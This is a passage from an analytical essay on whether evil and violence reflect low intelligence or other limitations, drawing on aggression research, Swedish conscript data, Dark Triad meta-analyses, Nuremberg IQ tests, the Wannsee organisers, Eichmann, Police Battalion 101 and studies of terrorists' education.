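Psychologists distinguish between reactive aggression, a heated response to a threat or provocation, and proactive aggression, which people use calmly to get something they want. A man who punches someone for shoving him in a bar is being reactive, while a hired killer is being proactive. Some violence is both. Someone who fears an attack, for example, may calmly decide to strike first.

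Low fear seems to go mainly with cold, or proactive, aggression. Gao, Tuvblad and colleagues (2014), in *Skin conductance fear conditioning impairments and aggression*, measured proactive and reactive aggression in young people at 10, 12, 15 and 18, and tested at 18 how readily they learned to fear a warning signal. Those who had been high in proactive aggression throughout learned poorly, but those high in reactive aggression did not. Since the fear test came last, years of proactive aggression might have made them less fearful, rather than low fear making them aggressive.

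Fear can restrain some people from violence but drive others to it. Sterzer notes that some antisocial people have amygdalas that respond more strongly than normal, and that their aggression may come from heightened anxiety. The offender study that separated psychopathic traits also found that people with more antisocial traits were more anxious, while those with more egocentric traits were less anxious.

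### Baumeister's four roots

In *Evil: Inside Human Violence and Cruelty* (1997), the psychologist Roy Baumeister argued that evil has four roots: gain, threatened self-regard, idealism and sadism. A robber who kills a witness acts for gain. Threatened self-regard makes people attack those who insult or humiliate them. Idealists do terrible things for a cause they believe is good, and sadists hurt people because they enjoy it.

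Threatened self-regard is the closest of the four to fear, since an insult can lower someone's standing. But Baumeister rejected the popular belief that violent people secretly think badly of themselves. In an experiment published in 1998, he and Brad Bushman insulted or praised students' essays and then let the students blast the supposed critic with noise. Narcissists (people with a grandiose view of themselves) who had been insulted were the most aggressive. Low self-esteem made no difference. Narcissists may still be frightened underneath, but showing that would take evidence other than their aggression.

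Baumeister also asked why evil isn't more common when its causes are so widespread. He answered that people usually control their violent impulses, and that evil begins when self-control fails. This explanation also treats evil as a product of limitation, and it fits the narcissist who loses his temper. It fits idealists less well, because suppressing pity and spending years planning an attack takes a great deal of self-control. An idealist may also feel fear and empathy but think it his duty to ignore them.

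### People who enjoy hurting others

Baumeister thought that only a small minority of people who do evil are sadists. In his theory of how sadism develops, a person feels sick the first time he hurts someone, and his body counters the distress with a pleasant feeling, much as a parachutist's terror gives way to elation. If he repeats the act, the distress fades and the pleasure grows, but guilt stops most people from getting that far.

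Milder forms of sadism may be fairly common. In 2013, Erin Buckels and her colleagues asked 71 people to choose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and putting a hand in ice water. Killing the bugs, which had names such as Muffin and Tootsie, meant dropping them into a coffee grinder. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* explains that the grinder was fake and no bugs were harmed. Just over a quarter of the participants chose to kill the bugs. This group had the highest average score on a sadism questionnaire, and those in it who scored higher enjoyed the job more.

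In a second experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. When this was easy, sadists did it, and so did people who scored high on psychopathy or narcissism. When participants had to earn the chance by doing a boring task first, only the sadists were willing to.

The samples were small, and grinding up a bug is very different from torturing a person. The finding is also slightly circular, because a questionnaire that asks people whether they enjoy cruelty should identify those who do. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, sadism scores correlated at 0.44 with people's willingness to do harm they had read about, but only at 0.22 with their pleasure in reading about it. Attitudes to the victim also matter. According to *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, people who saw themselves as more similar to the bugs killed fewer of them.

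Blair's theory can explain a swindler who is untroubled by his victims' misery, but it can't fully explain sadists. If they only failed to notice suffering, they would have no reason to seek it out. Calder argued that a malicious torturer's desire for her victim's pain is more than a lack of goodness. The second experiment supports him, because a lack of compassion alone would not lead people to do a boring task for the chance to hurt a stranger.

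## Do violent and callous people score lower on intelligence tests?

On average, men convicted of violence score lower on intelligence tests than other men, but callous and manipulative people score about the same as everyone else. This contrast matters for the claim that evil is a sign of low intelligence, because exploiting people for years usually takes far more planning than throwing a drunken punch.

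### Seven hundred thousand conscripts

The best evidence on crime comes from Sweden's army and court records, which the heart-rate study also used. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, linked these records for 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975. The men took the army's intelligence test at about 18, and the researchers looked for violent convictions between 1973 and 2009. They counted homicide, assault, robbery, kidnapping, arson and threats, but left out sexual crimes because these may have different causes.

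The army's nine-point scale had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Among full brothers, the largest group the researchers analysed in detail, 6.6 per cent had at least one violent conviction. These men averaged 3.9 on the test, and the others averaged 5.2. The gap (d = 0.72) equals about 11 IQ points. The paper's own figures don't support its conclusion that the gap is more than a standard deviation. The difference is large, but if you picked one man from each group at random, the convicted man would have the higher score about 30 per cent of the time.

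Lower scores went with more violence at every level of the scale, so a few men with very low scores can't explain the pattern. The most serious offenders, men convicted of homicide or robbery, averaged 3.6, slightly less than the 3.8 averaged by men convicted of assault.

Sofi Oskarsson and colleagues have since studied why many sons of convicted parents never commit crimes. They followed nearly 500,000 Swedish men born between 1958 and 1992, some for up to 48 years. According to Örebro University's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* (2025), men who scored higher on intelligence tests were less likely to have a conviction of any kind, whether or not a parent had one. This extends the earlier finding beyond violence but doesn't independently confirm it, because the two studies probably include many of the same men. The study also weakens the case that a slow heart rate makes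 people commit crimes, because genes or surroundings that siblings share explained most of the link between the two.

### Comparing brothers

Childhood deprivation might cause both low scores and violence, so researchers usually adjust for family circumstances. When Frisell and colleagues adjusted for income, town size and growing up with a single mother, the coefficient for the link between scores and violence hardly changed, going from −0.19 to −0.18.

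The coefficient comes from a probit model, which assumes that each man has a hidden tendency towards violence, that these tendencies follow a bell curve, and that a man is convicted if his tendency passes a threshold. A coefficient of −0.19 means that the tendency is 0.19 standard deviations lower for each extra point on the nine-point scale. If a man has a 6.6 per cent chance of a violent conviction, a similar man who scores one point higher has a chance of about 4.5 per cent.

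But income is a crude measure of home environment. Brothers who grow up together share their parents, their neighbourhood and much else that no census records. If these shared conditions explained the whole link, the lower-scoring brother in a pair would be no more likely to commit violence than the higher-scoring one. Two earlier studies found no significant link within families, but one compared only 105 delinquents with their siblings and the other had 411 twins. Frisell and colleagues had 119,195 pairs of full brothers and thousands of pairs of half-brothers.

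| | Coefficient among men in general | Coefficient within pairs of brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Full brothers raised together | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 |

The link was weaker within pairs of brothers who had more in common. With a coefficient of −0.10, one extra point on the test lowers a risk of 6.6 per cent only to 5.4 per cent.

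The link is about half as strong when researchers compare brothers, but family background doesn't explain all of that drop, because errors in the test also weaken the link. Brothers tend to have similar abilities, so comparing them removes much of the real variation, while a bad night's sleep or a lucky guess still affects each brother separately. Noise therefore makes up a larger share of the difference between their scores than it does between unrelated people. Frisell and colleagues calculated that, if the test was as reliable as they think, noise alone would weaken the coefficient for full brothers to between −0.14 and −0.17. The observed coefficient was −0.10, so something that brothers share does explain part of the link. But the observed coefficient is still roughly 60 to 70 per cent of what they would have expected if family background played no part.

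Even this remainder may not be an effect of intelligence. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that differ between people, so comparing them can't rule out genes that make someone both impulsive and bad at tests. Brothers can also have different experiences. If one suffers a serious head injury, he may become less intelligent and more violent, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that his lower intelligence caused the violence.

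### Guessing intelligence from a conviction

The Swedish figures make it possible to test the marker thesis on real people. Suppose that "low" means a score of 4 or less, which corresponds to an IQ below about 96. The convicted men have an average of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 1.7, and the others have an average of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 1.9. If both groups follow a bell curve, the calculation goes like this:

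1. The boundary between 4 and 5 is 4.5, which is (4.5 − 3.9) ÷ 1.7 = 0.35 standard deviations above the convicted men's average. About 64 per cent of them fall below it.
2. The same boundary is (5.2 − 4.5) ÷ 1.9 = 0.37 standard deviations below the other men's average. About 36 per cent of them fall below it.
3. In a group of 10,000 men, 660 have a violent conviction and 9,340 don't. Applying the two percentages gives the table below.

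| | Violent conviction | No violent conviction | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 4 or less | 421 | 3,328 | 3,749 |
| Score of 5 or more | 239 | 6,012 | 6,251 |
| All | 660 | 9,340 | 10,000 |

About 11 per cent of the low scorers have a violent conviction, compared with about 4 per cent of the rest. Of the men with a violent conviction, 64 per cent have low scores, compared with 37 per cent of men overall. A violent conviction is therefore evidence of a below-average score, but more than a third of convicted men do not have one.

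"Below average" is also a broad definition of low intelligence. If low intelligence means the bottom two steps of the scale, an IQ below about 81, only about 21 per cent of the convicted men qualify, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Inferring low intelligence in this narrower sense from a man's violence would be wrong about four times in five. However, only about 6 per cent of the convicted men score 7 or more (an IQ above about 111), compared with a quarter of the others. These last figures are rougher, because the bell curve is less accurate at the extremes.

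### Why low scores might lead to violence

One explanation is failure at school. A boy who finds reading hard may give up, spend his days with other truants and leave with few prospects, so he has less to lose by going to prison. In some studies, adjusting for school performance weakens the link between intelligence and crime. Frisell and colleagues warn that this adjustment can mislead, since a chaotic home might cause both the bad marks and the crime. Children with low scores are also more likely to have serious behaviour problems before they start school, so failure at school can't be the original cause.

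Antisocial behavior could also lower test scores. Children who play truant learn less, and a young man with a grudge against authority may not try very hard on the army's test. Swedish courts can convict people from the age of 15, so some of the men may have had convictions before they took the test.

Another explanation is poor executive function. Executive function is the set of mental skills people use to plan, keep a goal in mind and resist their first impulse. A man who is bad at stopping himself may throw a punch that another man would only think about. In one test of these skills, a person sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. Across 39 studies with 4,589 participants, antisocial groups scored 0.62 standard deviations lower than others on tests of executive function. But antisocial people may do worse on mental tests in general, and researchers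 haven't established that their executive function is especially weak.

Self-control as a personality trait doesn't explain the link, because it is almost uncorrelated with intelligence. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, pooled correlations between many personality traits and mental ability. Self-control had a correlation of 0.01 with general ability, based on 55 samples and 36,714 people. An uneven temper had a correlation of −0.29, so people who lose their tempers easily tended to score lower. Temper might therefore help explain fights and assaults, but its correlation with fluid ability (skill at solving unfamiliar problems) was only −0.06, so its link with intelligence may depend on which kind of test people take.

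If any of these explanations is right, it supports the view that some violence is a product of limitation, but only the school failure explanation gives low intelligence itself a large role.

### The ones who get away

Frisell and colleagues think court records probably exaggerate the link, because less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify, worse at lying and less able to cope with interrogation.

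Even a moderate bias could change the answer. In the table above, 421 of the 660 convicted men, or 64 per cent, have low scores. If violent men with average or high scores were only half as likely to be convicted as those with low scores, we would have to count each of the other 239 men twice to correct for the bias. Low scorers would then make up 47 per cent of violent men, which means they would still be over-represented but would no longer be the majority.

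The bias is probably not that large. In self-report studies, people who admit to more crimes also have lower scores. In 1988, the psychologists Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested for the bias directly among young teenagers in New Zealand. Delinquents known to the police scored no lower than those who admitted to similar offences but had escaped attention. This is good evidence about fights and vandalism, but a teenager doesn't need much skill to avoid arrest for breaking windows, so it is weak evidence about adults who plan a murder or hide a fraud for ten years.

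A larger problem is that a register of violent crime leaves out most of the harm that people do through decisions at work. Suppose the head of a food company learns that a batch of baby milk is contaminated, but forges the test results and sells it anyway. He might kill more children than any murderer in the Swedish records and never be convicted of a violent crime. To run the company, he probably needed qualifications that most of the convicted men lacked. Some very harmful acts are therefore open only to highly educated people, though this doesn't mean that intelligence makes people fraudulent.

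For *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson asked people with exceptionally high IQs, many of them members of a high-IQ society, which crimes they had committed, and interviewed some of them at length. Many admitted to breaking the law. People who volunteer for such a survey may not be typical, so it can't show how common crime is among the very intelligent. But it does show that some people with very high IQs commit crimes, and that studies of prisoners will tend to miss them.

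### Evil geniuses and people with no better option

Fiction has many brilliant psychopaths, such as Hannibal Lecter, the cannibal psychiatrist in *The Silence of the Lambs*. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern concept of psychopathy, also listed "good intelligence" among the psychopath's features.

Most of the research on this question concerns the Dark Triad, three overlapping personality traits: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people). *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) sets out two opposite predictions. According to the "evil genius" hypothesis, intelligent people are more likely to have these traits, perhaps because they can get away with treating others badly. According to the "compensatory" hypothesis, less intelligent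 people are more likely to have them, because people who can't get what they want by honest work turn to manipulation.

The data supported neither prediction. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, the average correlations between intelligence and the three traits were between −0.05 and 0.03. O'Boyle and colleagues concluded that people with these traits are "neither brute dullards nor evil geniuses on average". Their analysis left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, so it may have missed the most extreme cases.

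A later review, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019), did include prisoners. It found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, and a slightly stronger one, −0.13, for antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that depends more on behavior than on personality. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) covered 143 studies and found almost the same correlation for psychopathy (−0.075). The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were about 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero, but they were based on far fewer people.

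With a correlation of −0.07, intelligence accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in psychopathy. If both traits follow a bell curve, the most psychopathic tenth of the population would have an average IQ of about 98. About 55 per cent of them would score below average, compared with 50 per cent of everyone, so psychopathy is a very weak sign of low intelligence.

One result in Michels's review doesn't fit the rest. Seven research teams supplied their original data, and in the combined group of 966 people the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −0.32. Within most of the seven studies, it was only around −0.1. The single studies may have understated the link, because correlations look weaker when everyone in a sample is similar. Height, for example, is a poor guide to success among professional basketball players, since nearly all of them are tall. But combining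 samples can also create a correlation. If one team tested very psychopathic prisoners who had done badly at school, and another tested milder offenders with average scores, there would be a strong link in the merged data even if there was none within either group. Michels gives more weight to the full set of studies, which seems right. Even if −0.32 were correct, more than a quarter of the most psychopathic tenth of people would have above-average intelligence scores.

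Studying prisoners can also hide a link between psychopathy and low intelligence. If each makes a person more likely to go to prison, intelligent prisoners will tend to be more psychopathic than intelligent people outside, since something other than low intelligence usually put them there. Among prisoners, this would partly cancel out any tendency for psychopaths to be less intelligent. This can't explain the near-zero result that O'Boyle and colleagues found, because they included no prisoners. But many of their participants were students, a fairly uniform group, which could also hide a link.

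### Reckless psychopaths and charming ones

The average for psychopathy combines two groups of traits that relate differently to intelligence. Factor 1 covers charm, lying, grandiosity, callousness and lack of remorse. Factor 2 covers impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and a history of breaking rules. In the 2018 draft of Sánchez de Ribera's review, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, the correlation with intelligence was 0.005 for Factor 1 and −0.09 for Factor 2. Michels likewise found lower scores among reckless people and no difference among manipulative ones.

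Violence and callousness give such different results because low scores go with the reckless side of psychopathy, which gets people into fights and into court. The Swedish register probably included many hot-tempered men and few careful fraudsters. The most widely used test of psychopathy also counts a criminal record as a sign of it, so part of the −0.09 reflects the same link between crime and low scores.

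The final version of the review by Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues divided Factor 1 as well. Charming and manipulative people scored higher than average on intelligence tests, while callous people scored lower. Both differences must be small, since they almost cancelled out in the draft. Manipulation and callousness therefore seem to be separate traits, and intelligence seems to help a little with manipulation.

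Stanek and Ones report a stronger link between intelligence and compassion, but their results for closely related traits don't support it. The correlation between general ability and compassion was 0.26, which would make compassionate people noticeably brighter. That figure comes from 357,568 people but only 17 samples, so one or two very large samples probably account for most of it. General ability correlated only 0.02 with nurturance, 0.00 with lack of aggression and −0.01 with agreeableness as a whole. The correlation between fluid ability and compassion was −0.07, so more compassionate people did slightly worse. If intelligence made people compassionate, these results should at least point in the same direction.

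Their figures for manipulation are just as inconsistent. Machiavellianism had a correlation of 0.01 with general ability and 0.20 with fluid ability. The second figure would support the idea of the evil genius, but it comes from only 1,070 people. In a group of 71,738, people who avoided manipulating others did slightly better on tests of fluid ability (a correlation of 0.09).

People who want to manipulate others aren't necessarily good at it. Michels argues that researchers have too readily assumed that people who score high on the Dark Triad are skilled manipulators, despite little evidence that they get further in life than others. Narcissists, for example, think they are unusually intelligent, but they do no better than other people on intelligence tests.

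### Do manipulators understand other people?

General intelligence might be the wrong ability to measure. A manipulator needs cognitive empathy, the ability to tell what other people are thinking and feeling. Psychologists distinguish this from affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling. A swindler who can tell that a pensioner is lonely has cognitive empathy. If her loneliness makes him sad, he has affective empathy too.

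*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies of the Dark Triad and empathy, with 5,328 participants from the general population.

| | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| Narcissism | 0.06 (could be zero) | −0.13 |

Narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were all associated with less sharing of other people's feelings. Their links with understanding those feelings were weaker, and narcissists didn't seem to lack this ability at all. Machiavellians reported slightly less of it than average, which is further evidence against the evil genius hypothesis because they should need it most. Results for psychopathy varied widely between studies, with correlations from about −0.04 to −0.57.

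These figures come from questionnaires in which people rated their own empathy, and these ratings often don't match how well people read others. Someone with no interest in other people's feelings may say he doesn't understand them because he has never tried. A narcissist may say he understands everyone because he thinks highly of all his abilities. The correlation of −0.23 for psychopathy could therefore reflect a lack of ability, a lack of interest or both.

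If a callous man can't tell that he is frightening his wife, teaching him to recognise the signs might get him to stop. But if he can tell whenever he bothers to look, the same lessons would only make him better at frightening her.

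## How intelligent were the people who organised mass atrocities?

In late 1945, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to 21 leading Nazis held in the Nuremberg prison for trial by the Allies. Their average score was 128. Most people like these don't appear in court records of violent crime.

### The Nuremberg scores

Gilbert used a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue, one of the most popular intelligence tests of the time. According to The Vintage News (2016), scores from 80 to 119 counted as normal, and scores of 128 or more, which about 2.2 per cent of people reached, counted as "very superior". Twelve of the 21 defendants scored 128 or more. The scores listed on the website Famous Trials range from 106 for Julius Streicher, the editor of a violently antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, a former economics minister. Hermann Göring, the most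 senior defendant, scored 138.

| Outcome of the trial | Men | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death sentence | 11 | 126 | 106–141 |
| Prison | 7 | 128 | 120–138 |
| Acquittal | 3 | 136 | 130–143 |

The three men the court acquitted, including Schacht, had the highest average IQ. Three people are too few to support any conclusion, and a verdict is only a rough guide to how much harm a man did.

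The scores are also rough. The Paris Review's *The Nazi Mind* says Gilbert had trained in social psychology and had little experience of diagnostic testing, but was the only American officer on the prison staff, apart from the chaplains, who spoke German. In *Bats and Dancing Bears*, an interview by Sina Najafi, the neuropsychologist Eric Zillmer says the defendants competed with one another and asked to try again when they got something wrong. Göring was delighted with his score until he learned that two others had scored higher, and then called the test unreliable. The test also compares people with others their own age, so Schacht, who was nearly 70, needed fewer right answers than a younger man to get the same score.

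Other problems could have lowered the scores. The prisoners were in solitary confinement and facing execution, and Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy, often claimed to have lost his memory. Gilbert also wasn't a neutral observer. Dimsdale (2013), in *Anatomy of Malice*, points out that Gilbert and the prison psychiatrist, Douglas Kelley, had to assess the prisoners, keep up their morale and advise the prosecution, and that both were pursuing their own ambitions. But Gilbert had no obvious reason to make the defendants look clever, and Zillmer says the Americans in charge of the prisoners disliked the results.

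Even if every score was ten points too high, the average would still be 118, and only Streicher would fall below 100. The scores can't show that Göring was cleverer than Albert Speer, the armaments minister, but they do show that these men, as a group, were not unintelligent.

### Doctors of law and philosophy

On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior officials met in a villa beside Lake Wannsee, in Berlin, to discuss what the Nazis called the "Final Solution", the murder of Europe's Jews. Their job was to coordinate the work of ministries and police departments. DW's *Wannsee Conference* stresses that they didn't decide on the murders that day. Jasch and Kreutzmüller, in *The Participants*, count ten who had been to university and eight who had doctorates, when only a few Germans in a hundred went to university. One was Josef Bühler, a baker's son with a doctorate in law, who helped to govern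 occupied Poland and asked at the meeting for the programme to start there.

Jasch and Kreutzmüller add that a doctorate in law or philosophy was much easier to get in the 1920s than it is now. Eight of the men had studied law, which was common among top civil servants. The men in charge were not the ones with doctorates. The five who had not been to university included Reinhard Heydrich, who called the meeting, his subordinate Heinrich Müller, who headed the secret police, and Adolf Eichmann, who wrote up the minutes.

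Heydrich ran the Reich Security Main Office, which combined the secret police with the intelligence service of the SS, the Nazi party's elite force. In *An Uncompromising Generation*, the historian Michael Wildt studied 221 of the office's leaders. About two-thirds had been to university and nearly a third had doctorates. Most were too young to have fought in the First World War, and many had become radical nationalists as students. Christian Ingrao's *Believe and Destroy* follows about 80 SS intellectuals, including lawyers, economists, historians and geographers. Many of them later took part in the killing in eastern Europe.

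Some of the organisers led Einsatzgruppen, the mobile squads that followed the German army into the Soviet Union and shot Jews and others in huge numbers. Otto Rasch, the first commander of one of the four squads, had two doctorates. Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded another, had studied law and economics and worked at an economic research institute. He calmly told the Nuremberg court that his men had killed about 90,000 people in a year.

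Ingrao takes seriously these men's belief that Germany was fighting for its survival against enemies who wanted to destroy it. They used their training to make that belief look scholarly. A historian could write reports on which regions had supposedly been German for centuries, and an economist could calculate how many people would have to be removed so that German settlers could live there. This partly fits the idea that evil comes from fear, although these scholars had helped to invent the danger.

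### Why bright leaders don't show that brightness breeds evil

Governments choose ministers and department heads partly for ability, and people who can't manage a budget or a railway timetable rarely keep such jobs for long. The heads of a harmless government would probably have high scores as well, so these careers are not evidence that intelligence makes people evil.

The intelligence of the people who organised a massacre can be misleading, because it may reflect how the government recruited its officials rather than who was willing to help. Suppose that 10 per cent of a country's very able adults would agree to help organise a massacre, compared with 20 per cent of its other adults. If the government uses only its own officials, and recruits them through an exam that only the very able can pass, all the organisers will be very able, even though very able people were half as likely to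 agree.

Gilbert could not tell whether ability made any difference at Nuremberg, because he had no comparison group of ministers, generals and bankers who had similar jobs elsewhere and had never persecuted anyone. Kelley, who spent five months with the prisoners, thought they would not have stood out in such a group. He wrote that men like Göring "are not rare" and could be found behind big desks all over the United States.

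The scores do show that high intelligence doesn't reliably stop people from organising mass murder. The Nazis had no trouble staffing the Reich Security Main Office with graduates. Educated Germans in general didn't stay away from the regime either. In *Doctors under Hitler*, the historian Michael Kater found that about 45 per cent of German doctors joined the Nazi party, a much higher share than in the whole population. This figure avoids the selection problem, because Kater counted doctors in general rather than starting with the guilty ones. But joining the party is not the same as taking part in murder, and some doctors joined only to protect their careers. Intelligence might still make people somewhat less willing to take part in atrocities, as in the imaginary country.

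### Counting offenders and counting victims

Convicted men score below average and the Nuremberg defendants scored well above it. These findings don't contradict each other, because how likely people are to do harm is a different matter from how much harm they can do. The harm to expect from a group of people depends on both:

expected harm = chance that a member does serious harm × average harm done by those who do

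Greater ability could make people less likely to do serious harm but increase the average number of victims of those who do. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people of low ability, 40 commit a serious act of violence against one victim each. In a group of 1,000 people of high ability, only 10 do serious harm. Nine of them have one victim each, but the tenth runs a ministry and has 10,000. Members of the abler group are a quarter as likely to do serious harm, but the group has 10,009 victims instead of 40.

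Of the 50 offenders, 80 per cent are of low ability, but highly able offenders are responsible for harming more than 99 per cent of the victims. Counting offenders shows what evildoers are usually like. However, someone who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible should focus more on the few capable people with power who harm most of the victims.

It isn't easy to say who is responsible for each death, because Ohlendorf needed hundreds of men to carry out his orders. He killed on that scale because the state gave him men, guns and permission. A brilliant clerk who hated Jews just as much but had no power could have killed only a few people. More ability usually makes someone with bad aims more dangerous, but it also lets people do more good, so this isn't a reason to prefer stupid rulers.

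### What was wrong with them?

If the organisers didn't lack intelligence, they may have lacked something else. Gilbert thought that Göring lacked moral courage. During an inkblot test, in which people describe what they see in a series of random shapes, Göring had flicked at a red spot with his finger. After the verdict, Gilbert told him that he had been trying to wipe away the blood, and that this showed he was "a moral coward". But Gilbert already knew what Göring had done, and he probably wouldn't have said the same about an innocent man who flicked the card. This is the circular argument that Barbara Wootton complained about, though the inkblot test makes it look scientific.

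Zillmer, Archer and Castino, in *Rorschach Records of Nazi War Criminals*, later reanalysed the inkblot records with modern scoring methods and concluded that no single diagnosis fitted such different people. Dimsdale adds that many of the defendants loathed each other. But Zillmer says that the 209 people tested before a war crimes trial in Copenhagen, mostly rank-and-file Nazis and Danish collaborators, tended to oversimplify problems and were easily influenced by authority. That would be a limitation, perhaps partly an intellectual one, but inkblots are a weak way to measure it.

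Hannah Arendt attributed thoughtlessness to Eichmann mostly because of the way he talked. *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) describes a man who spoke in stock phrases, apologised that official language was the only kind he knew, and didn't notice when he contradicted himself. On the gallows he said he did not believe in life after death, then told the witnesses that they would all meet again soon. Arendt thought he had no strong motive beyond his own promotion and was almost incapable of seeing anything from another person's point of view.

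The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth argues in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* that this was largely an act. In the 1950s, Eichmann lived under a false name in Argentina, where he wrote long defences of what he had done and recorded interviews with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. More than a thousand pages of transcripts and notes survive. In them, Eichmann describes himself as both a cautious bureaucrat and a fanatical fighter for his people. He says he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted, and regrets that they didn't.

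In Jerusalem Eichmann was trying to save his life, so it helped to seem a dull man who had followed orders. In Argentina he was talking to admirers and may have boasted. But the Argentine evidence is more convincing because it fits his conduct. He had done the job with great energy for years, and in 1944 he went to Hungary and sent more than 400,000 Jews to Auschwitz in under two months. Arendt had seen only a small part of the Argentine material.

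Neither Arendt nor Stangneth thought Eichmann was unintelligent. Stangneth's evidence rules out the idea that he never considered what the trains were for, but it doesn't completely refute Arendt, because a fanatic can write pages of argument without once imagining what it is like to be on the train. That sort of thoughtlessness is closer to a lack of empathy, or an unwillingness to question a cause, than to an inability to think. If Stangneth is right, idealism, one of Baumeister's four roots of evil, describes Eichmann better than carelessness does.

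### Bonhoeffer on stupidity

Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a Lutheran pastor whom the Nazis hanged in April 1945, did blame stupidity. At the end of 1942, after ten years of Nazi rule, he wrote an essay for his friends in the resistance, calling stupidity a more dangerous enemy of the good than malice. He argued that people can protest against malice or use force to stop it, and that it usually leaves the malicious person at least a little uneasy. A stupid person, he wrote, is perfectly content and dismisses any fact that contradicts him.

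People who quote Bonhoeffer's essay on stupidity often miss his definition of it. He calls it a human defect rather than an intellectual one, and says that some people with very agile minds are stupid while some slow ones are anything but. He thinks people become stupid more than they are born that way, especially when a political or religious movement is gaining power. They give up their independence and repeat slogans, so that talking to them feels like talking to the slogans. He concludes that explaining things to them is useless until something frees them from the power that has hold of them.

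Anyone who cites Bonhoeffer to show that evil people have low intelligence therefore has his view backwards. His account risks being circular if the only sign of this stupidity is support for the Nazis, but he describes signs that an observer could look for separately. A researcher might show people evidence against a claim their leaders had made about something harmless, such as the size of the harvest, and see whether they could take it in. If those who couldn't later did the most harm, that would support a version of the limitation thesis.

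### The men who pulled the triggers

The policemen in Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) had far less schooling than the SS academics. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had just under 500 men, most of them middle-aged, working-class and from Hamburg, and few had stayed at school beyond 14 or 15. In July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them, in tears, to kill the Jewish women, children and old people in the Polish village of Józefów. He then said that any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did. The others shot about 1,500 people that day. Some found ways to stop once the killing had begun, but Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of those told to shoot carried on. By the end of 1943, the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

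Browning thinks the pressure to conform mattered most. A man who stepped out left an unpleasant job to his comrades and risked looking weak. Fear of punishment explains little, because defence lawyers never found a case in which refusing to shoot unarmed civilians had led to severe punishment. In Rwanda, by contrast, many of the killers Straus interviewed had expected a beating or worse if they refused. The historian Daniel Goldhagen studied many of the same testimonies as Browning and argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men killed because they hated Jews and thought it right. Both accounts rely on what the men told investigators in the 1960s, when admitting to hatred could have counted against them in court.

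Nobody tested the policemen's intelligence, and leaving school at 14 was normal for workers of their generation. Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, who ran his family's timber business, was one of the few who refused from the start. He later explained that he didn't care about promotion in the police because he had a business to go home to. By his own account, he differed from the others in how little he needed the battalion's approval, which an intelligence test would not have measured.

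### Terrorists with degrees

The Nazis might be a special case, since Germany had unusually good universities and a powerful civil service. Terrorist groups are a useful comparison because they operate in many countries and recruit volunteers.

In "Education, Poverty and Terrorism" (2003), the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková compared 129 dead fighters of Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia militia, with other Lebanese people of similar age. About 28 per cent of the fighters came from poor families, compared with 33 per cent of the others, and about 47 per cent had at least some secondary education, compared with 38 per cent. Krueger and Malečková also found, in a 2001 opinion poll, that better-educated Palestinians were no less likely than others to support armed attacks on Israelis.

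These differences are modest, and education is only a rough proxy for intelligence. Many of the Hezbollah fighters also died fighting Israeli soldiers who were occupying southern Lebanon, which isn't the same as murdering civilians. The differences could again reflect selection. In "The Quality of Terror" (2005), the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argued that terrorist groups often have more volunteers than they need and choose the most capable. Attackers could then be better educated than average even if poor, uneducated people were more eager to join.

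Terrorist groups have good reason to choose bombers carefully. The economists Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi studied Palestinian suicide bombers from 2000 to 2005 and found that older and better-educated bombers attacked more important targets, killed more people and were less likely to fail or get caught. This is evidence that ability can increase the scale of harm among people who have all agreed to carry out a suicide bombing.

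In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog studied the education of violent Islamists from Muslim countries. Of those whose university subject they could trace, about 45 per cent had studied engineering, several times the share of engineers among graduates there. The engineers weren't especially likely to be bomb-makers, so terrorist groups' demand for people who can build bombs doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Gambetta and Hertog give two other explanations. Many engineers in these countries had worked hard for a degree that led to no suitable job, and engineering may attract people who like order and dislike ambiguity. In support of the second, they note that engineers also turn up among right-wing extremists but seldom among left-wing ones, who more often studied the humanities or social sciences.

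Both explanations are compatible with high intelligence, since engineering is hard to get into. An engineering degree is still not a useful warning sign, because almost no engineers become terrorists. The pattern also varies by place. Gambetta and Hertog found that jihadists who grew up in Western countries were much less educated than those from the Muslim world, and many had a history of petty crime.

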